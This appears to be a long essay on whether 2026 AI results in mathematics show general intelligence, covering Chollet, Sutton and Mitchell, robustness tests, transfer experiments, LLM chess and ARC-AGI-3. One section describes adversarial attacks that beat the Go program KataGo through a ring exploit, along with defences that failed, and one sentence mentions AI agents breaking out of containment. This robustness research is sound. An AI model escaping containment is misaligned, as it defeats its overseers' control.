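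Lean checks the steps of such a proof, so people can trust it without reading all 17 million lines. They still have to make sure that the final statement and its definitions express the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof rests on no extra assumptions, but those parts are short enough to read. These checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true. Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it.

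Alpöge had some part in the mathematics as well as in choosing the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Who did what

The three results described as "solved by AI" differ greatly in how much people contributed. For the unit distance problem, people chose a set of questions, and the model produced the proof on its own. For Navier–Stokes, people also decided which problem looked most promising, moved the agents and circulated their ideas. For the Riemann hypothesis, one mathematician worked with a model throughout the proof. The unit distance result is therefore the best evidence of the three for what a model can do unaided, although the other two theorems are more famous.

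The method also differs from AlphaProof's, which searched for each proof inside Lean. For Navier–Stokes, the agents first wrote an ordinary mathematical proof, and a language model then translated it into Lean. Tao noted in September that such translation had become "remarkably feasible". Because Lean can check the translated proofs, people don't have to read the failures, which greatly reduces the work of running thousands of agents whose ideas will mostly be wrong. Quanta Magazine points out that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one they set out to prove. If the translation had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean would have accepted a proof of a much weaker theorem.

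People have also done much of the work to make the proofs understandable. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were not getting much out of the solution. Tao regards solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of mathematical understanding, and thinks that without that understanding even the Navier–Stokes question matters less than popular accounts suggest.

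Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University wrote a two-part guide to OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), they say that they wanted to make the argument readable and claim no original mathematics. Their next paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), does contain original mathematics. It removes several stages of the construction and replaces an infinite series of corrections to the main flow with a finite procedure. Lei and Ren finished it less than twelve weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so specialists were already building on the machine's proof.

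### What remained hard

P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem were still open in late November, according to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium problems. This is little evidence of the limits of AI, since people had also failed to solve them.

Progress has been slower in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, and a standard procedure generates infinitely many more fractional solutions from it. The rank is the number of independent starting solutions of this kind, which is 1 for this curve. According to the Quanta article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. They used a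 technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. The new records are advances, but modest ones compared with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians more often mention theory building and the choice of questions. Leykekhman, comparing mathematics with chess in November 2026, thought people were still better at developing theories, though perhaps not for much longer. He expected machines to be good at finding connections between distant fields because they have learned from the whole mathematical literature. The unit distance proof uses such a connection.

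Leykekhman's comparison also suggests why theory building might be harder to automate. A chess player can test a new idea in a game, but mathematicians sometimes take a long time to accept one, and they forget some completely. Lean can verify a proof immediately, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Leykekhman proposes giving an AI Euclid's postulates and no human proofs, much as AlphaZero received only the rules of chess, to see what mathematics it develops. AlphaZero could learn from wins and losses, but in this experiment someone would have to define success, because a program can derive endless true statements that interest nobody.

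### Counting only the best moments

Leykekhman quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in a 1953 memoir that one careless move may lose a chess game, while in mathematics "it is only one's best moments that count". A single successful approach can make a mathematician's reputation, regardless of what else they tried and discarded. Leykekhman adds that Magnus Carlsen is great less because of brilliant attacks than because he rarely makes mistakes.

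A chess program that made a losing blunder on one move in 100 would make at least one in about a third of its 40-move games. A system that finds a correct proof once in 100 tries can still succeed by trying often enough, because a proof assistant rejects the incorrect proofs. Deep Blue and AlphaGo had to be reliable to win their matches. The 2026 results show how good the mathematical systems' best work is, but not that the systems are as reliable.

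They also don't show how many problems the systems failed to solve. Suppose one company tries 1,000 open problems with a 1% chance of solving each, and another tries 20 with a 50% chance. Each can expect about ten solutions, and their announcements might look equally impressive. But a mathematician with a particular problem to solve would have good reason to prefer the second company's system.

OpenAI has published only fragments of this information. In its May announcement, it mentioned a collection of Erdős problems but not how many there were or how many the model failed to solve. In September its agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write, and used about 130 billion of them to solve Navier–Stokes. The other 170 billion included the successful work on the Euler equations and the attempts on the remaining Millennium problems. The researchers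 reassigned the agents before they had finished those attempts, so the attempts were not a fair test. OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but only after one of them had solved it, so the success rate is probably higher than it would be on open problems in general.

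## Theoretical arguments about narrow skill and general ability

Even a complete record of successes and failures would show only how good these systems are at mathematics. People have long disagreed about whether such skill is evidence of other abilities, and much of the disagreement is about how the machine acquired it.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet doubts that victories over human champions show general ability, because developers can improve a program's performance on one task without making it any better at handling new ones. They can build knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's team did, or train it on more data. His extreme example is a table that stores a good response to every situation in its training data and, in a new situation, returns the response for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game, but it would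 have almost no ability to deal with anything else.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The last three quantities are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task well. Suppose that for some card game this program is 1,000 bits long. A system's prior knowledge is 0.1 if what it contains at the start would supply 100 of those bits. Its experience is 0.3 if its lessons offer 300 useful bits that it doesn't yet have. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing given only the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that gets every lesson right. It is zero if behavior that worked in the lessons also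 works in real games.

Two hypothetical systems, Quick and Slow, start with the same knowledge and take the same lessons. Quick goes through the lessons once, while Slow has to repeat them ten times. The repetitions count as experience because they contain information that Slow failed to absorb before. A third system, Preloaded, already plays well when its developers switch it on.

| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
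|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| Slow | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| Preloaded | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Quick's score is 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.35, five times Slow's, though nobody watching them play could tell them apart. Preloaded, which resembles Deep Blue, scores zero because it had nothing left to learn. Chollet's full measure also weights each task by how much people value it and averages over all the tasks a system can learn.

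Chollet argues that the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, who could have applied it to many other problems, and that the program was only their product. He likewise distinguishes a training procedure, which may be intelligent, from the trained network it produces, which only has skill. AlphaZero fits this distinction well because the same procedure trained a separate network for each of three games, and each network could play only its own game.

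AlphaGo Zero still learned something that carried over to positions it had never seen. Its 4.9 million training games contained roughly a billion positions, but almost any new game soon reaches a position that was not among them. Copying the move from the most similar position would often be disastrous, because moving a single stone can change who wins. Chollet calls this ability to handle new examples of a familiar task local generalization. Broad generalization would let a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and he thought in 2019 that arguably no AI system had it. He also observed that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. AlphaZero's method has since been applied to mathematics in AlphaProof, which uses none of AlphaZero's skill at games.

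The measure is hard to use in practice because no procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program for every task. Anyone who applies the formula has to guess at the numbers, as in the table. The measure also ignores computing time. Shannon's minimax search, run to the end of every possible game, is a short program that plays perfect chess but needs 10⁹⁰ years for a move. Taken literally, the measure therefore treats chess as a game with almost nothing to learn beyond the rules. Chollet says one could add a term for efficient computation, but he left it out because he thought efficient use of information mattered more for research at the time.

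François Chollet wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, which is also the principle behind ARC, his set of visual puzzles. Open conjectures meet this demand better than chess or Go matches do. Nobody could have built the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem into a model, because nobody had it. But Chollet also wants to limit practice to a human amount, and models trained on much of the world's mathematical writing have had far more than that.

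### The first-step fallacy

An older objection is that success at one task may not bring researchers any closer to general intelligence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls it a fallacy to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first step fallacy" for this assumption. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the term to the claim that every improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon. The monkey could keep improving by climbing taller trees, but it would never reach the moon that way.

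Mitchell found the same language in descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She and Dreyfus both say the missing ingredient is common sense, the background knowledge people use without noticing. In the 1980s, for example, companies built "expert systems" out of rules that specialists had written down. The systems often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they hadn't thought to include.

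Deep Blue fits this argument, because a machine that searched a thousand times as many positions would still only have played chess. GPT-3 fits it less well. Its successors hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, so it now looks like a step towards broader ability. Mitchell also listed conversational companions among the technologies that were proving harder than people expected, but they became common within a few years.

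The inference Dreyfus criticized is still invalid, since nobody could have known from GPT-3's successes alone what later models would do. But that is no reason to think any particular success is a dead end. Judging that requires looking at what later systems reused. Google DeepMind reused AlphaZero's method in AlphaProof, whereas no language model builds on Deep Blue's 8,000 chess patterns.

### The Bitter Lesson

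The milestones would be more informative if they had a common cause, and Sutton (2019) proposes one in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a domain into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a rival approach that could use more computation overtook them. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use almost any amount of computation.

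Sutton's first examples are chess and Go. His next is a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, in which programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computing. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people. Neither speech nor vision is a game with exact rules, so these examples suggest that the pattern extends beyond well-structured problems.

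Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about neural networks, objects that Deep Blue owed its success to expert knowledge as well as search. For example, when a rook's path was blocked by its own side's pawn, Deep Blue still gave the rook about half the credit for an open path if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers considered this rule critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach, tried in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He accepts that AlphaZero and MuZero support Sutton, but points out that the "ultimately" in Sutton's claim could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton's lesson therefore does little to help predict when a machine will master a new domain.

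The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replies that human ingenuity is still needed, but people now put it into designing the network, assembling the data and planning the training. Image-recognition networks, for example, are built to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. People would not make that error, because they know that stop signs are red.

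AlphaGo Zero's development partly supports Brooks, since better network design added hundreds of rating points. But the design of the network's layers contained no knowledge of Go, and Sutton does not object to this kind of ingenuity. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they improve with more computation and do not depend on more human input.

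By that standard, Sutton finds language models a mixed example. They can absorb enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from what people have written, and he expects the supply of that text to limit them. He also separates mathematics from most other tasks. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him why the approach that had won olympiad gold could not extend to other domains. Sutton answered that mathematics is "more like standard planning". A computer can work out the consequences of a mathematical assumption, whereas the consequences of an action in the physical world "have to be learned".

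Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo and the mathematical systems succeed because people already know the rules that lead from one position, or one stage of a proof, to the next. He could think of no system that learns such rules for itself and then plans with them, though he suspected there might be a few exceptions. MuZero does both, but it plans one action at a time. Sutton wants a system that can plan a flight to another city without planning each footstep to the gate.

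### Moving the goalposts

People can also respond to a milestone by deciding that the task was mechanical and never required intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes to Hofstadter the view that people do this to keep humanity special. A friend of the article's writer, Deni Ellis Béchard, believes that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI systems humanlike, or even superhuman.

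The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the complaint more angrily in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He recalls that in 2006 even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed by AI agents that break out of containment and by AI that solves major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium problems. Both have now happened. He accuses those who remain unmoved of playing a "shell game" by claiming that nobody ever doubted the latest achievement and promising to reconsider after the next one. He describes his own position as the sceptical view of 2006, honestly updated.

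*A very short history of some times we solved AI* (2020), by Togelius, who studies AI and games, sarcastically lists occasions when researchers had apparently created true intelligence, from the Logic Theorist through Deep Blue and AlphaGo to GPT-3. Togelius thinks that moving the goalposts is "not really a problem", because people learn something from each machine about the task it has mastered, including whether the task needs real intelligence. He doubts that even people have general intelligence, and thinks they have a collection of strategies suited to a world they mostly built for themselves.

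*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, adds that the full extent of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. Engineers can't learn how a self-driving car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it can't drive enough miles to meet many emergency crews until it can handle rubbish. One driverless car entered a construction site and stopped in wet concrete, a problem few people would have anticipated.

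A little probability shows when it is fair to move a goalpost. Suppose that someone gives a new machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and assumes that such a machine would certainly play championship chess. If a narrow machine had only a 5% chance of doing so, a victory would raise the probability of general intelligence to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

Deep Blue then shows that search and a handwritten evaluation function are enough to win at chess. If a narrow machine really has a 90% chance of winning, the same victory raises the probability of general ability only from 10% to 11%. From then on, the observer has good reason to treat winning at chess as weaker evidence of general ability.

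This supports Togelius on chess, but Aaronson's complaint is still fair. People can reasonably discount a test after learning how a machine passed it, but not merely because a machine passed it. Anyone who discounts the 2026 proofs the way they discount Deep Blue's victory should be able to name a narrow method that produced them, and general-purpose language models are not an obvious example of one.

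Naming a test in advance prevents this kind of evasion, but it does not make the test a good one. Newell, Shaw and Simon named chess in advance but were wrong about what it required. Aaronson's colleagues in 2006 were also thinking about whether AI had begun to transform the world, which is a different question. Aaronson believes it has, but that the change is "wildly unevenly distributed"; for example, he still unloads his own dishwasher.

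### What changed with mathematics

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaProof could each do only one thing. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof, general language models took over from specialized systems. The kind of machine changed more than the subject did. Scientific American notes that these models also discuss science, build websites, translate speech and draft wills.

The variety of tasks that machines can now do is the best reason to think that much of the gap to general ability has closed. When only people could do all these tasks, one explanation was that people have a general capacity to learn. A programmer can write a shortcut for chess, but it's much harder to believe that every one of these tasks has its own shortcut.

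The models are broad within mathematics too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of the subject. It counts 63% of these as complete solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, far less than the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes used. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, so it is hard to argue that the models are merely good at finding one unusual object.

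Unlike the May announcement, this release included the number of attempts, about 4,000, so the model's success rate can be calculated. It made progress on about 9% of the problems and completely solved about 6%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A mathematician who solved 6% of the major open problems in every field would be the greatest in history, but someone using the model should still expect it to fail on any particular problem.

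These results contradict some earlier claims about the limits of language models. Roitblat argued in 2025 that the models could repeat known solutions to "insight problems" but could not solve one whose answer nobody had found. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Trying every arrangement would take a person far too long, but the colors of the squares show that it is impossible. Each domino covers one dark and one light square, and the missing corners are the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. The unit distance proof required a similar change of viewpoint, which specialists had missed.

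Aaronson made the point with a joke in the title of his 20 November post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Critics in 2021 had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together without understanding them. Aaronson added a note for readers who took the title as an insult to the models.

Mowshowitz quotes a stronger claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky says that the methods behind the proof should generalize to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He adds that people could no longer suspect that AI had only solved famous problems that happened to be easy for it, because they had singled out the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. If he is right, how far AI remains from general ability depends on how many human tasks have a definite test. Programming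 tasks often have one, but it may take years to learn whether a friend's advice was good, and we may never find out.

People who think that most of the distance remains can start from the same condition. *The AI Progress Paradox* pointed out that AI was matching people on tasks that took only a few minutes of thought and needed no context, the kind an employer could give a new recruit in the first five minutes. Models can now work on a problem for much longer, as the 88 hours of work on Navier–Stokes show. But mathematics still needs little context, since even a Millennium problem comes with a complete statement of what would count as a solution. The essay compares such successes to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is impressive but doesn't lead anyone to expect the player to win the Tour de France next. The comparison works better for a series of mathematical results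 than for a model that can also write software and hold a conversation.

People also still do much of the work around a proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that AI has crossed a threshold, but that researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Roitblat would add the design of the network, the choice of training data and much else. He argues that a machine can't be generally intelligent while people do these things for it, because a general intelligence should be able to do them itself. This is a high standard, since few people could do them all either, but a mathematics result doesn't test whether a machine can do this work.

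Chollet's criterion gives a different reason for doubt. A model may be able to do many things because its training data covered nearly everything people write about. Its range would then be poor evidence that it could learn something outside that data. Solutions to open problems are evidence against the most extreme version of this view, because they were not in the data, but they don't show how quickly a model could learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

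Sutton objects that language models stop learning when their developers release them. The weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it. Patel replied that a model can still adapt within a conversation, for example by noticing that its approach to a problem is wrong and starting again. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton to work on continual learning, accepts that new information can change what a model does next, but thinks this is no substitute for changing the weights. He gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

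## Controlled tests of transfer and robustness

Arguments about how a machine acquired its skill lead to testable predictions. If a program can handle only familiar situations, an unusual opponent or a reworded problem should make it fail. If it has learned something more general, training in one subject should help it in others.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program purely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

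The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules that computers use. This exploit was close to a technicality, and a rule against early passes stopped it completely. The team then trained a second attacker with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won without the exploit.

| KataGo's search for each move | Games | Attacker's wins |
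|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

Human amateurs beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The attacker had found a mistake that KataGo makes repeatedly, but it had not learned to play Go well.

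The mistake involves groups of stones that form a ring. In this simplified position, KataGo has the white stones (W), and the attacker has the black stones (B) inside and outside the ring:

```
. B B B B B .
B W W W W W B
B W B B B W B
B W B . B W *
B W B B B W B
B W W W W W B
. B B B B B .
```

The star marks the only empty point next to the white ring. If it is Black's turn, Black can play there and capture all 16 white stones. If it is White's turn, White can save the ring by playing in the centre and capturing the eight black stones inside. A beginner can see the danger by counting empty points, but KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture.

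Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Although the attacker loses to amateurs, it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

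The attacker did have the advantage that it could play any number of games against a KataGo that never learned from its losses. A human professional who fell for the trick once would probably look out for it in the next game.

### Trying to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where a ring attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a version released the following May. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same version, using a slightly different ring.

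Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training an attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring, while a vision transformer can compare distant points directly.

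| Defence | What it stopped | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | The original attacker | A new attacker won 56% of games against KataGo with 65,536 simulations |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The attackers from earlier rounds | The last attacker won 42% with 65,536 simulations; a separately trained one won 81% with 512 |
| A different type of network | – | Ring attacks |

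The separately trained attacker in the second row used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat. Another attacker exploited an unrelated mistake. It led KataGo to give up two stones for a recapture of one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made that recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

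The defences made attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this training might eventually make attacks impractical. But each defended program learned about the particular rings it had encountered, not the simple principle that applies to all of them. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program whose opponent always plays the way it does may never reach the positions that would correct its mistakes.

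*When Actions Disappear* (2026) later found brittleness in smaller games too. It used an adversary to take away some of the options available to programs that had learned poker and other games by self-play. In one family of simplified poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in the smallest version to 4.8 times in the largest. This is weaker evidence than the KataGo results, because a real opponent can't remove a player's legal moves.

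### Changing familiar mathematics problems

Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by altering a problem it already solves. Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, for a total of 36, and the model is asked for that total. Someone who understands the problem can still solve it if the baker becomes a florist, the 12 becomes a 15, or the problem adds that five of Tuesday's loaves had seeds on top. But a model that imitates the form of similar exercises might subtract the five.

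Early models often failed such tests. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the performance of many leading systems collapsed when problems were slightly reworded in MathCheck, a 2024 test. This was a strong reason to doubt what high scores on the original problems meant.

Changing the details of simple problems now lowers accuracy only slightly. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 school-level problems in their original form and with changes such as different names or numbers. When the model reasoned in ordinary language, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the changed problems. Letting it write and run computer programs did not make it more robust.

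Results vary more between models on harder problems in stranger formats. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American contest for school pupils. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Open-weight models also did much worse than the best two, and some got no answers right when the text was distorted or encoded visually. All the models did fairly well when only the meanings of words changed. Much of the remaining weakness may therefore come from difficulty reading the problem, which matters in practice, rather than from failing to understand the mathematics.

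An average can also hide a serious weakness. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the largest drop in accuracy that any one kind of change causes on problems the model always solves in their original form. If renaming the characters lowers accuracy from 100% to 98% but adding an irrelevant clause lowers it to 70%, the result is a 30-point drop. The original success counts as "spurious" if the largest drop is at least 25 points, as it is here. Some of the altered problems contain a contradiction, such as a baker who sells twice as many loaves on Tuesday but also fewer. The right response is to report that no solution exists, but a model trained on problems that always have answers may have had little practice at this.

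### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

The tests above change the problem but keep the subject the same. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured transfer between subjects. They trained copies of one language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, which the researchers had filtered to remove wrong answers. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The researchers then tested both copies in mathematics and other subjects.

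| Test | Before training | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

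The two copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but the one trained to imitate worked solutions got worse at several other tasks, including following instructions, where it lost 27 points. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared more than 20 existing models. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects, and those trained by reinforcement learning did better.

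One reason may be that imitation changes a model more. When a model learns to copy another's solutions, training adjusts everything that differs from its own style, whether or not it affects the answer. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and reinforces the ones that succeed. In the experiment, reinforcement learning mostly changed how often the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed how often it used many words irrelevant to the task.

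The positive transfer is less impressive than it first appears. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, the figures for reinforcement learning are

0.516 / 1.759 ≈ 29%

But most of the 0.516 comes from the conversation test, where the score nearly tripled from a very low start. Without that test, the result falls to about 5%. The original model also had no training as an assistant, so some of its low scores may reflect answers in the wrong form, and part of the improvement may come from learning to state answers clearly. The safest conclusion is that reinforcement learning on mathematics did little harm elsewhere and clearly helped with programming and science.

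Later experiments support that reading. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but produced limited gains outside mathematics. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) trained models by imitation on either mathematics or programming, and in every case they failed to generalise to the other.

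Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on data from each of four domains. The model's score on a mathematics test rose by about 20 points whichever domain the data came from. Logic and puzzle scores hardly improved unless the training data came from the same domain. A plausible explanation is that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from the text it was first trained on, and any practice at careful reasoning helped it use that knowledge. If so, the gains in mathematics came more from existing ability than from transfer.

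All these models are small. The companies with the strongest models train them on many subjects at once, so outsiders can't easily tell what any one subject contributed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reports on two families of models trained on Huan and colleagues' problems, still described the extent of transfer as "actively debated" in October.

### Language models at the chessboard

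Researchers have also tested whether general language models can play chess. These models can state the rules and were presumably trained on a great deal of text about the game, but their developers did not build them to play it.

In 2025 most large language models played chess badly. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) first tested models against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask for the current position and a list of legal moves at any time. Models trained to reason at length won an average of 45% of their games, and other models won less than 1%. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games because it could not checkmate the random opponent. The models without reasoning training lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for example by never choosing a valid move.

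OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better, winning all 30 games at its medium setting. At a lower setting, it played a chess engine with adjustable strength and earned a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average player there and far below a master.

The same model won an exhibition tournament for language models that Google's Kaggle platform held in August 2025. It won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. The Spectator's chess column described the games as a huge step forward from a couple of years before. It said the openings often made sense, presumably because the models had memorised them, but serious errors appeared later.

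Part of the problem is keeping track of the pieces. *ChessArena* (2025) tested a small language model that had received extra training in chess. Only 0.2% of its moves were illegal when it was given a list of legal moves, but the figure rose to 31% without the list. Without a list, 1.6% of o3's moves were illegal, though about half of its replies were in the wrong format. If each move independently carries a 1.6% risk, a player will attempt at least one illegal move in nearly half of 40-move games. Models released in 2026 still sometimes lost track of the board.

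These results are evidence against the idea that ability at mathematics and programming automatically makes a model good at chess. They are weaker evidence about what such a model could do with outside tools, because most of the tests allowed none. A model that can write software could write a chess program or simply run Stockfish, which would be cheating in a tournament but acceptable to an employer who wanted a good move.

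### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use new tasks, whereas altered problems and chess both use material that models have met in training. This is in keeping with his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. For example, if every shape in the sample pairs moves down until it hits something, the shapes in the new grid should do the same. The second version is harder than the first.

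The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces these puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to work out what the actions do and how to win, and then complete the game. The score depends on how many actions the player needs for each level compared with people who were also playing it for the first time (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A program therefore can't earn full marks by trying everything.

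People can solve all the games. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI systems scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the tests. By December, several models were close to the maximum.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
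| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

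Of the two setups, the standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. The standard setup treats every company's models alike, but the other seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from preserving its reasoning and condensing long histories.

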